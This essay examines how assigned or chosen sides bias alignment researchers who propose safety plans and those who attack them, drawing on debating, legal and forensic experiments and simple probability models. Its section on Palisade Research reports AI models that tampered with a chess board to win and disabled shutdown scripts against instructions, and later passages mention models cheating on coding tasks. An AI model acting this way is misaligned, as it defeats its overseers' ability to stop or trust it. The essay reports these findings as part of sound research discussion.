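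Critics who are paid for each flaw have a more obvious motive. From 2019, the curl project, which makes a free program for transferring data over the internet, paid people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped the payments at the end of January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he wrote that the scheme had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. The share of reports that turned out to be real had once been above 15%, but it fell below 5% in 2025. Stenberg complained that people tried to twist whatever they found into something terrible.

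The reward can't explain the fall by itself, because the project had been offering it for years. The bigger change was that AI tools let people write a convincing report in minutes without understanding the code. So the case is better evidence for the third premise than for the first, since bad objections multiplied when they became easy to make. Many of the people who sent them probably weren't motivated reasoners, because they may never have formed an opinion about whether the flaw was real.

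Failure stories also take little effort to write and a lot to answer. But alignment breakers usually write for people who know them and will remember a bad argument, and almost nobody pays them by the story. The scheme also served its purpose. The 87 flaws were real, even though some of the people who found them presumably wanted the money too.

### Soares's review of other people's plans

Nate Soares judged many alignment proposals in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). The hard bit that most concerned him was what he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI system will at some point start gaining abilities quickly by means other than its training, much as people owe many of their abilities to culture and textbooks rather than to their genes. He expects its good behaviour to fall behind. He complained that most of the plans he discussed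 did nothing about this.

Several of the researchers he criticised replied that he had described their work wrongly:

- The main author of an appendix on training AI systems to be truthful had never thought that such training was a plan for solving the central problems of alignment.
- A member of the group behind the diamond report wrote that they explicitly didn't think people could rely on asking an AI whether it was deceiving them, because it might not know.
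- Stuart Armstrong said that having an AI ask people about ambiguous cases was a minor part of his approach, and that he had repeatedly tried to play it down.
- John Wentworth, whom Soares had portrayed in an imaginary dialogue, had never spent much time on what the imaginary John called his main project.

Another reader said they would be embarrassed to publish a criticism of imaginary paraphrases when they could have quoted what people wrote. Soares had acknowledged this weakness in the essay.

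On the sharp left turn itself, Rohin Shah agreed that the plans he considered mostly didn't deal with it, and said this was because he thought it unlikely. He had found it hard to understand why Soares was so confident. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Christiano said he would be persuaded if people had examined a series of plausible approaches, seen each one fail, and then introduced the sharp left turn to explain what the failures had in common, but he didn't yet have the sense that this had happened. Wentworth sided with Soares on this point. He thought stating the problem properly might be the hardest part, in which case researchers who only work on difficulties they can already describe will miss it.

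A biased critic would have rejected nearly all the plans, but so would an accurate critic if the plans shared a fatal omission. The likelihood ratio for the rejections is therefore close to 1. The authors' admission that their plans didn't address the sharp left turn is also weak evidence, because it shows that Soares was right about what some of the plans lacked, but not that they needed to address it.

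The mistakes are more informative. A hurried but unbiased critic should make some mistakes that favour a plan and some that count against it, while a biased one should mostly make mistakes that count against it. All four mistakes above made the work look weaker or more naive than it was. However, authors have little reason to complain about a mistake in their favour, so their replies would mostly mention unfavourable mistakes even if critics made both kinds equally often.

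Other evidence counts against the idea that Soares rejected plans by reflex. He thought part of Wentworth's work attempted the real problem, and he had announced in 2020 that his own institute's main research programme had largely failed. But a person can be attached to the belief that a problem is very hard, and giving up on their own solution doesn't threaten that belief.

If Soares had first asked each author to approve a summary of their plan, readers could at least have ruled out misunderstanding. He did something like this later in 2022 with Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. According to *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, the two had a long written exchange and revised a summary of their disagreement until both were reasonably happy with it. They still disagreed, but each knew what the other thought.

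### When to repair a failure story

When a builder refutes a failure story, the breaker may come back with a slightly different one. Christiano did this to his own proposal, imitative generalization (the search for a model of the world that people can understand), with a story about an AI system that simulates the world atom by atom.

In the original story, the system can easily read the predicted data off its simulation. People want to know about things like diamonds and thieves, so they need extra facts about how atoms make up those things. These facts make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so a search that favours simple, accurate models will leave them out.

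Christiano breathed a "temporary sigh of relief" when he realized that no computer could simulate itself in such detail, but a system that reasons more roughly in unfamiliar concepts raised the same difficulty.

This repair was sound because the contradiction came from the amount of detail in the simulation, which the failure never depended on. The failure required only that the system's concepts be foreign to people and that translating them take some work. Christiano removed an assumption the story didn't need, which made the new version more probable than the old one.

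A bad repair usually adds an assumption. Suppose a breaker predicts that a reporter will learn to simulate people, and an experiment shows that it doesn't. The breaker then says that larger systems will. When a larger system doesn't either, the breaker says that it is hiding the behaviour until it matters. Both additions could be true, but if each has an even chance, the final prediction is at most a quarter as probable as the original seemed, and no behaviour during testing could count against it. The breaker should acknowledge this and say what result would refute the latest version.

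The less probable story might still be a counterexample under the worst-case standard, but someone estimating the chance of a disaster has to lower the estimate after each failed prediction. It is unfair to defend a story as merely possible when someone attacks it and then cite it as evidence that disaster is likely.

Builders' repairs deserve the same scrutiny, since an assumption that saves a proposal is also one more thing that has to be true.

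Christiano's relief suggests that he would have liked the story to stay refuted, so motivated reasoning is unlikely to explain the repair. His motives were mixed, though, because he also hoped that unifying many failure stories might explain why alignment was impossible, and he counted this as a second way for his research to succeed.

### Critics who gave up an objection

Some critics have entirely withdrawn an objection that would have been a triumph if correct. In April 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten much of the new cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. Eight days later, after Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found a mistake in one step, Chen acknowledged in a note that the main claim no longer held. Cong Ling did much the same after Saarinen's analysis of the first HAWK attack.

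A specific, checkable error probably made these withdrawals easier, as a checkable proof did for HAWK's designers. Withdrawals in alignment are more often a matter of judgment. In 2021, the alignment researcher Alex Turner and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of situations, the best strategy for most goals involves keeping options open or gaining power. Other people cited the theorems as a reason to expect AI systems to seek power. Turner later objected because the theorems are about the best possible strategies, which training doesn't produce. The proofs were still correct, so nobody could have forced Turner to object.

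It is hard to tell how common such withdrawals are. A breaker can quietly stop using an argument, and few people will notice.

### Palisade Research and alarming experiments

Critics who run experiments choose which ones to run. Palisade Research is a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control and explains the risk to politicians and the public. In one experiment, an AI model playing chess against a strong program tried to win by tampering with the board or disabling its opponent. In another, some models disabled a script that was meant to shut them down, even when the researchers had told them not to.

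Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising appeal from December 2025, mentions that *Time* and Fox News covered this work and that a congressman cited it at a hearing. It also says the organisation had about seven months of funding left. A finding that models shut down when asked would probably have attracted less attention and fewer donations.

A critic suggested, in a few lines of mock code, that Palisade thinks of an experiment, changes it until the result looks scary, and then publishes it. The critic added that an organisation could do this and still describe every result honestly.

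A member of Palisade's staff said this was close to Palisade's approach but different in an important way. Palisade publishes what it finds interesting or surprising, they said, and would have published a result that weakened its political case. When choosing what to investigate, it looks for behaviour that current models can show, that matters to its account of how AI could take over, and that non-experts will understand and find emotionally striking, whether through surprise or fear. In one demonstration, people try to solve a cipher, then watch an AI model work through it, and stop objecting that AI can't really think. An earlier version used graduate-level mathematics and impressed people much less because they couldn't follow it.

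The critic then went through Palisade's publications from before 2025. Nearly all of the seven projects were alarming, but at most one had much to do with AI systems acting on their own. The staff member, who had joined in November 2024, said this was about right, and that Palisade had started out making scary demonstrations and had since become more focused.

The staff member also said that most of the research couldn't change their own view of the danger. If current models couldn't copy themselves, for example, the staff member would still expect later ones to manage it. Many of the experiments were meant to show other people that a step in the argument could happen. A colleague compared this to the work of researchers who believe that smoking causes cancer and set out to prove it. The colleague argued that such researchers can do good work if they report negative results and don't exaggerate.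 The colleague had expected some models to cheat at chess but hadn't been able to predict which ones.

Palisade Research seems to report results that don't suit it. Its shutdown experiments grew out of an internal request for evidence that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like power. The results didn't really show that, and Palisade published them anyway. It later repeated the experiment with a robot and reported that telling the model to allow shutdown made resistance less common but didn't eliminate it. Palisade also publishes its transcripts and code for the chess and shutdown experiments.

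The published experiments are still not necessarily a fair sample. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations that researchers could devise. If they try 20 unrelated situations, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one alarming result, which they can report accurately. That result refutes the claim that models never behave this way, whatever the researchers hoped to find. But readers can't tell from it how common the behaviour is unless they also know about the other 19 attempts.

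Palisade may now have even more reason to prefer striking examples. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Palisade's founder, Jeffrey Ladish, had come to think there was plenty of research on how AI can evade control, and that the field needed people who could explain it to the public.

### Mechanize and unfalsifiable stories

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the company Mechanize, make a broader complaint about breakers in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares tell failure stories that no evidence could refute. Mechanize makes simulated work tasks for training AI systems and wants to automate as much of the economy as possible, so it would lose business if governments accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's case for stopping AI development. They begin the essay by saying that critics think the company's work will destroy the world.

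Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training will give AI systems alien motives, and that such systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues object that a theory about future systems is credible only if it makes some testable predictions about today's. They say that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares give this little weight because companies train AI models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare that reasoning to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

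S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that no current model could take over or survive without people, so a model with bad motives would have nothing to gain by trying. If so, both sides predict mostly friendly behaviour for now, and seeing it shouldn't change anyone's mind. Barnett had made a similar complaint before, and one person who answered him pointed out that if two theories predict the same observations up to the disaster, the optimistic one is as untested as the pessimistic one.

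The founders' criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's record is harder to answer. They say the pair didn't foresee today's language models or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, but have always maintained that the new evidence fits their theory. If that is accurate, the pair seem to have made a series of bad repairs, and their theory gets little credit for matching the new evidence because they stretched it to fit.

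The founders' alternative may be just as flexible. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of alien motives, including models that cheat on programming tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are distinctly human. But companies train these models on so much human writing that almost anything a model does will resemble something a person has done. The founders don't say what a model would have to do to count as alien. S.K. suggests one candidate, a fascination with spirals that several models share and nobody has explained.

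When the essay was reposted on another forum, readers told Barnett and colleagues that they were wrong to dismiss arguments because they weren't experiments, since some dangers may not appear until systems are much more capable. One reader wanted them to answer the strongest case for doom, even if other people had made it. Another thought it was fair to answer the book that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to publish. A third saw "bad blood" and compared the founders to meat eaters who attack vegans out of irritation. Someone replied that the irritation was understandable because Yudkowsky writes so contemptuously about people who disagree with him. Wanting to get even with an opponent could bias a critic as much as money does.

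The founders' motives don't determine whether they are right. One of their arguments is that evolution could shape human motives only through genes, whereas gradient descent adjusts every number in an AI system, so evolution's failures are a poor guide to what training will do. Anyone can assess that argument without knowing who pays the founders. One critic replied that finer control doesn't help if many different sets of motives fit the same training data. This is the same problem as with the honest reporter and the human simulator. But another reader, asked why so few people had discussed the essay, guessed that the founders had put others off by defending their company with bad arguments, and was less interested in engaging with their other work.

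## What being given a side does to judgment

The founders of Mechanize and the pessimists they criticise chose their own sides, so it is hard to tell whether the choice shaped their beliefs or followed from them. Assigning sides at random removes this difficulty. The experiments closest to the work of builders and breakers come from debating competitions, mock lawsuits and a study that misled forensic experts about who had hired them.

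### Debaters who draw a side by lot

Competitive debaters argue whichever side they draw. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, used this practice to study 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions with 19 motions. For each motion, the debaters learned their side, prepared for 15 minutes without looking anything up, and debated for about an hour. They answered questions just before and just after the debate.

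Debaters answered three questions. When the motion was to regret the EU's freedom of movement, for example, they first estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free zone. They then estimated the probability that the side in favour of the motion would win at least half of the debates in other rooms. Their own room was excluded so that their opinion of their own skill would not affect the answer. Finally, they divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one that campaigned for free movement. Accurate answers to the first two questions raised their chance of a cash prize.

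The table shows how much more the debaters arguing for a motion favoured it than those arguing against it did.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate | Gap before, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about facts | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 points | 0.26 |
| Confidence in the case for the motion | 5.9 points | 7.9 points | 0.23 |
| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps | 0.05 |

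A standard deviation measures how much answers vary from person to person. A gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, as on the first two measures, means the average debater arguing for the motion favoured it more than about 60% of those arguing against it did. If the draw had no effect, the figure would be 50%. The gap in donations before the debate was small enough to be due to chance.

Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about 21% as large as the average effect in seven laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may prefer to publish large effects, and that laboratory researchers may pick topics likely to produce them. The gap in factual beliefs did vary by topic. It was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, while a few other motions produced no gap.

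After an hour of argument, the gap in factual beliefs had shrunk slightly and the gap in confidence had grown slightly (from 6.9 to 7.9 points at the two online competitions, the only ones that measured it before and after), but both changes could be due to chance. The debaters had been listening, since on average they could name 3.5 arguments for the other side afterwards, up from 2.8. The study would probably have detected a halving of the gap in factual beliefs but could easily have missed a smaller reduction. By the next day, after at least one debate on another topic, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the original debate.

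Larger rewards for accuracy didn't clearly help either. At the online competitions, the prize for each question was randomly set at 5 or 50 euros. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, which could be chance but isn't good evidence that money makes no difference. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes another experiment in which people played prosecutors and defence lawyers. A reward of 100 euros for correctly predicting the court's ruling did not reduce their bias.

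The gap in factual beliefs was 4.1 points among debaters with more years of debating than the median, and 10.0 points among the rest. The gap in confidence was about the same in both groups. Experience was not randomly assigned, so the smaller gap in beliefs may arise because people who are less prone to the bias stay in debating longer.

The debaters' one-sided preparation explains part of the effect. They thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounted for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. Debaters could correct for having searched mostly on one side. If they don't, the reason may be motivated reasoning or simple oversight. If it is oversight, a role can bias someone who has no wish to reach a particular answer. A breaker who has spent a month looking only for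 ways a proposal could fail might make the same mistake.

### Experts who think one side has hired them

Forensic experts are supposed to give the same opinion whoever pays them. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were, using two standard scoring instruments. They all had the same files, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores.

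The two sides' average scores differed by up to 0.85 within-group standard deviations (*d* = 0.85). With a difference that large, the average expert on the prosecution's side would give a higher score than about 80% of the experts on the defence's side.

Researchers had already seen opposing experts in real cases give the same sexual offenders different scores, each tending to suit the expert's own side. But Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that lawyers may hire experts whose views suit them. In the experiment, a random draw decided which side each expert seemed to be working for, so lawyers' choices can't explain the difference in scores there. The researchers surveyed the experts afterwards and found that many knew about the allegiance effect but did not think they were vulnerable to it.

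The largest difference is more than three times the debaters' gap, though comparing the largest of several results with an average is unfair. The experts also had a possible reason to disagree that the debaters lacked. The debaters knew their sides were assigned at random, but an expert might take a prosecutor's interest in a case as a sign that the offender was dangerous. That would be weak evidence, since a prosecutor would usually want a high score whatever the offender was like.

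In a 2016 experiment, McAuliff and Arter asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old who had allegedly been abused. Some experts saw an interview full of suggestive questions, and others saw a much sounder one. Only the experts who saw the sounder interview planned testimony that favoured the side that had hired them. (The title of Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, reverses this finding.) When the flaws were blatant, the experts had less room to emphasise what suited their side. McAuliff and Arter note that most real interviews fall somewhere between very good and very bad, so experts may often have that room.

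Even with the sounder interview, the experts' ratings of the child's accuracy and the interview's quality didn't differ significantly by which side had hired them. The side affected what they planned to talk about more than what they thought. A breaker who writes only about a proposal's weaknesses may likewise have a balanced opinion of it.

The experts on both sides also concentrated on the weaknesses of the evidence. McAuliff and Arter suggest that weaknesses are easier to point to because one flaw can spoil an interview, while a good interview has to be almost flawless. One flaw can also defeat a proposal under the worst-case standard, so a reader with no assigned role might spend most of their time on flaws and look like a biased breaker.

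### Learning one's role before or after reading the case

Another series of experiments used a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. Pairs of students played the two parties. They read the same 27 pages of testimony, predicted what a judge had awarded, said what settlement would be fair, and then had 30 minutes to settle before the judge's decision took effect. Every five minutes of delay cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. Stark and Milyavsky report that in the first version, in 1993, students playing the motorcyclist predicted an award $14,527 higher than students playing the driver did, a gap of nearly half the actual award of $30,560.

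In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock and colleagues (1995) varied when the students learned their roles. One group learned them before reading the testimony. The other learned them just before negotiating, after reading the testimony and making both judgments. According to Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, the students who knew their roles from the start settled less often and took longer.

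Both groups knew their roles while they negotiated, so the important difference was whether they had read the case as partisans. According to Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the design was based on the hypothesis that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

The result is less certain than its fame suggests. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller. When they combined the old and new data in a Bayesian analysis, a model with no effect was more credible. They still called the replication a success because the effect was in the same direction as in the original. It seems safer to conclude that the order probably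 matters, but by an unknown and possibly small amount.

Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to protect people from it. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that warning the negotiators about the bias had no effect on its size or on whether they settled, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case did. The negotiators who were warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. The judges at the online debating competitions predicted the debaters' gap in confidence almost exactly and overestimated the gap in factual beliefs, so people experienced in debating expect this bias, yet debaters still show it.

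### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Giving someone a side to argue also affects the people who listen to them. A group that worries about agreeing too easily may appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the majority regardless of their own view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagree.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. They learned that two other people shared their preference for a low amount. In some groups, a third person argued for a high amount, using the same scripted arguments each time. The experimenters presented this person either as sincere or as someone they had asked to play devil's advocate. Participants who heard the devil's advocate tended to think of more support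 for their original view instead of considering alternatives.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of the solutions groups produced. Groups with a sincere dissenter again did better than those with a devil's advocate, even when the group knew that the advocate privately agreed with the position being argued. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

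The arguments in the scripted experiment were identical, so these experiments don't establish that sincere dissenters have better arguments. Evidence on whether believers argue better is mixed. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match the side they drew scored slightly higher, though this could be chance. *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (Eigen and Listokin, 2012) found that in mock appeals at four American law schools, the students most overconfident about their side got worse marks for their legal writing.

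### Roles drawn by lot, chosen or taken in turn

Suppose a group of alignment researchers draws lots to decide who will defend a proposal (the builders) and who will attack it (the breakers). The debating results predict that the two sides' views will begin to diverge while they are still preparing, and that an hour of argument won't close the gap. If their average probability for a failure story would otherwise have been 50%, a gap as large as the debaters' would put the builders at about 46% and the breakers at about 54%. That difference would matter little unless the decision was already close, but the forensic results suggest that the gap could be much larger. The gap should be smaller if everyone reads the proposal and writes down an estimate before the draw. Separately, Nemeth's results suggest that colleagues who know a breaker was assigned the role by lot may treat a good objection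 as part of an exercise.

Most builders and breakers choose their roles because of what they already believe. Suppose that, before taking up any role, the future builders would give the failure story a 30% probability and the future breakers 70%. Adding the debaters' gap would put the two groups about 47 points apart. An observer might attribute the whole difference to their roles, although 40 of those points were there from the start. If the same people were assigned roles by lot, only the gap caused by the roles would remain, apart from chance differences.

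Argument may also do less to narrow the gap when people choose their roles. Debaters whose politics matched a motion were 4.6 points more favourable to it in their factual beliefs before the debate, but only 1.4 points afterwards. Both estimates are imprecise, so some of the fall may be chance. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that political differences faded because many debaters were arguing against their own politics, while the debate kept reinforcing their assigned side. A pessimist who works as a breaker doesn't get this moderating effect, because the role and the belief favour the same conclusion. Choosing a role does have the advantage of sincerity, which seems to make colleagues think harder about an objection.

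One person can also build a proposal and then try to break it, as Christiano did with his own proposal for imitative generalization. None of the debaters or students argued both sides of the same question, so the evidence here is indirect. Political differences faded, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that arguing against a belief can weaken it. But the debaters' bias lasted into the next day, so someone who builds in the morning and breaks in the afternoon probably starts the afternoon with some of the builder's beliefs. The bargaining experiments suggest that the first role may have more influence because it shapes how a person first reads the evidence. Someone taking both roles would do well to build first on some proposals and break first on others, and see whether their verdicts change.

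Years of switching sides may help. The experienced debaters had argued for and against many kinds of motions, and their gap in factual beliefs was less than half that of the others. But their results are a poor guide to what happens to someone who spends years arguing only one side.

Of the participants in these experiments, the students in Eigen and Listokin's mock appeals spent the longest in a single role. They drew their sides at random, and by the end they overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had drawn. They had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case over several weeks, according to a Harvard discussion paper by Spamann, who found a similar bias in law students after 40 minutes or less. The bias can therefore begin quickly and still be present weeks later, but we can't tell from these two studies whether it grows in between.

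Builders and breakers may spend years on a research programme, long enough to gain a reputation for being right about one side, which debaters couldn't do in 15 minutes of preparation. They also have time to run experiments and discover that they were wrong, while the debaters weren't able to look up facts. Debaters are also trying to win, whereas researchers on the same team may be trying to agree, and Schwardmann and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to people who are looking for consensus. These experiments can't show whether someone who has been a breaker for ten years is more or less biased than a debater. Finding out would require assigning researchers to a side at random for years, and few would accept that.

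## Whether opposed biases cancel or compound

People often defend setting a breaker against a builder by arguing that their opposite biases will cancel, so someone who listens to both should end up near the truth. Experiments on taking a side measure how biased each person is, but not what a third person can learn from hearing both.

A few small models make this easier to think about. Their numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for alignment researchers. All but the last model assume that the builder and the breaker make mistakes independently, so if one is wrong about a story, the other is no more likely to be wrong about it.

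### What a judge learns from two partisans

Suppose a judge thinks a failure story is 20% likely to be realistic and asks the builder and the breaker for one-word verdicts. The builder answers "unrealistic" for 90% of unrealistic stories and 60% of realistic ones. The breaker has the opposite bias and answers "realistic" for 90% of realistic stories and 60% of unrealistic ones.

The judge starts at a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The builder's "unrealistic" has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.9, or 2/3, which counts slightly against the story. The breaker's "realistic" has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.6, or 3/2, which counts slightly for it. The two ratios multiply to 1, so the judge ends up back at 20%.

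| Builder says | Breaker says | How often | Combined likelihood ratio | Judge's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic | Realistic | 54% | 1 | 20% |
| Realistic | Realistic | 12% | 6 | 60% |
| Unrealistic | Unrealistic | 30% | 1/6 | 4% |
| Realistic | Unrealistic | 4% | 1 | 20% |

When the builder and the breaker disagree, their biases cancel in the sense that they don't mislead the judge, but the judge doesn't learn anything either. The judge learns something only when one of them gives up the expected answer. A builder who concedes that the story is realistic raises the probability to 60%, and a breaker who withdraws the story lowers it to 4%.

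Two neutral assessors would not necessarily have served the judge better. If realistic and unrealistic stories were equally common, the builder and the breaker would each be right 65% of the time. If two neutral assessors had that accuracy on every kind of story, the judge would put the chance that a story is realistic at only 46% when both said "realistic", and at 7% when both said "unrealistic". They would disagree less often than the partisans, but their agreement would be weaker evidence.

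How much a concession is worth depends on how rarely the builder makes one by mistake. Suppose a very stubborn builder concedes that a story is realistic for 10% of realistic stories and 1% of unrealistic ones. If this builder concedes and the breaker agrees, the judge should put the probability that the story is realistic at 79%, but the builder concedes only about 3% of all stories. A builder who never concedes gives the judge no information. Someone who has moved on to another project may concede 40% of realistic stories and 30% of unrealistic ones, just to be gracious. That concession should bring the judge's estimate only to 33%.

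What someone has conceded also matters. The researchers who told Soares that their plans didn't deal with his sharp left turn were not conceding that it was likely.

### When a charge of bias is relevant

Suppose the judge hears only the builder's verdict that a story is "unrealistic". A judge who knows about the builder's bias should lower the probability that the story is realistic from 20% to 14%. A judge who mistakes the builder for a neutral expert, right 90% of the time about both realistic and unrealistic stories, will lower it to 3%, so telling this judge about the builder's motive corrects a real error.

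If the builder instead gives a reason, such as that the story requires a computer to run a complete simulation of itself, the judge can check it. The builder's motive has no bearing on whether the reason is true. The same goes for a breaker. HAWK's designers could check the proof from the researchers who attacked it, so nobody needed to know how badly those researchers wanted to succeed.

Most arguments about alignment can be checked only in part. A judge may be able to check every statement in an argument but not whether its author left something out. The medical device company's analyst made a series of choices that were each reasonable, but nearly all of them favoured the device. Knowing who paid for such an analysis is a good reason to look for missing estimates, but not to reject the ones that hold up. An opponent who knows the subject may be the best person to find what is missing.

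An experiment with AI debaters suggests that opposed arguments can help human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of an AI model argue for opposite answers to questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. The share of judges who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. When a single advocate argued for a right or a wrong answer and took the judge's questions, the share showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

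This supports having two sides, but the judges had only two answers to choose from, so 57.6% is not far above guessing. The debaters also argued as instructed, so this tests opposed arguments rather than opposed wishes. When Carro and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges, one model's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after the debates, and another's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be chance.

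### Unequal biases and unequal numbers

People usually argue about how likely a failure story is, so suppose the builder and the breaker now give the judge probabilities. Without bias, both would say 20%. The builder's bias divides the odds by 3, which gives 8%, and the breaker's multiplies them by 3, which gives 43%. The judge can pool these estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying them together and taking the square root:

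pooled odds = √(1/12 × 3/4) = 1/4

The pooled estimate is 20%, so the biases have cancelled. If the breaker multiplies the odds by 9 instead, the breaker's estimate becomes 69% and the pooled estimate rises to about 30%. In general, the pooled odds are too high by a factor of √(breaker's factor / builder's factor).

The result also depends on the pooling method and the number of people on each side. A judge who takes the arithmetic mean of 8% and 43% gets 25%, even though the biases are equally strong. With three builders and one breaker, all biased by a factor of 3, the geometric mean is 13%. A judge who knew everyone's factor could correct for the biases, but Little showed that watching how people respond to evidence isn't enough to tell a bias from an honest prior.

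Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *An Agent-Based Model of MySide Bias in Scientific Debates*, where they simulated ten scientists choosing between two research programmes. Each scientist prefers the programme with more arguments still standing, and the better programme's arguments are harder to attack. The bias affects only which attacks the scientists think of, making them more likely to come up with attacks on the other side's arguments than on their own.

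Without bias, most of the scientists came, on average, to prefer the better programme, however they were split at the start. With bias, when nine of the ten began on one side, that side kept the higher average support even if the other programme was better by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they began five against five, the average result was the same as without bias. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues also tried a shared standard that kept weak arguments out of the discussion, which helped, but less than an even split did.

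Alignment researchers aren't evenly split on most questions. If a company has fifty people developing a method and two looking for flaws in it, and all of them are equally biased towards their own side, the overall bias would favour the method. For opposed biases to cancel, better programmes must also have arguments that are harder to attack, which may not be true when the arguments are about possible failures that nobody can test.

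If the judge already leans towards one side, exaggeration by the other side can even make the judge more accurate. People tend to underestimate large quantities, and *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups* (2020) reports that giving a group a number that was too high could improve its estimates. The number had to be above the true value because most people moved only part of the way towards it.

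The same would be true of a judge who shares the builder's bias and so starts at 8%. If this judge moves only a third of the way towards the breaker's estimate in log odds, a breaker who multiplies the odds by 3 leaves the judge's estimate too low. The judge reaches 20% only if the breaker multiplies the odds by 9. This is a weak justification for exaggerating, though, because a breaker seldom knows how far the judge leans, and a neutral judge would end up with too high an estimate.

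### How a decision rule can compound errors

A judge often has to accept or reject a proposal, and the decision rule can turn small errors into large ones. Suppose one accepted failure story is enough to reject a proposal, as under the worst-case standard. If there are 20 bad stories against a sound proposal, and the judge wrongly accepts each with a probability of 10%, the chance that the judge accepts the proposal is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. With 40 bad stories, it is about 1.5%. To give the sound proposal an even chance against 20, the judge could wrongly accept each story with a probability of at most 3.4%.

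A builder who has the last word creates the opposite problem. If critics point out three real flaws in a proposal and the builder dismisses each independently with probability 0.6, the proposal has a 0.6³, or 22%, chance of going ahead with all three.

Both figures assume that the judgments are independent. If the 20 bad stories are variations on one idea and the judge accepts or rejects them together, the sound proposal survives 90% of the time. If the three real flaws are so alike that the builder's reason for dismissing one applies to all three, the flawed proposal survives 60% of the time. The number of distinct objections in a list of failure stories is therefore important.

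Equal biases in builders and breakers don't prevent these errors. If one accepted failure story is enough to reject a proposal, the builder has to rebut every one. The choice of rule should depend on which mistake is worse. People can return to a sound proposal they wrongly rejected, but if they wrongly accept a proposal and release a dangerous system, they may not get a second attempt. So a strict rule makes more sense for deciding whether to release a system than for deciding what to research, where throwing out 88% of sound ideas would leave the field little to develop.

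### Flaws that neither side sees

In the last model, the builder's and the breaker's errors may be correlated. Suppose a proposal has a 50% chance of containing a hidden flaw, and the builder and the breaker would each overlook the flaw 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss it 9% of the time. When neither reported a problem, the judge could then lower the probability of a flaw from 50% to about 8%.

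If the builder and the breaker have exactly the same blind spot, they both miss the flaw 30% of the time, and when neither reports a flaw, the probability that one exists falls only to 23%. The judge would have learned just as much from the builder alone. Hard work and a strong desire to find a flaw don't help a breaker who has never heard of the kind the proposal has.

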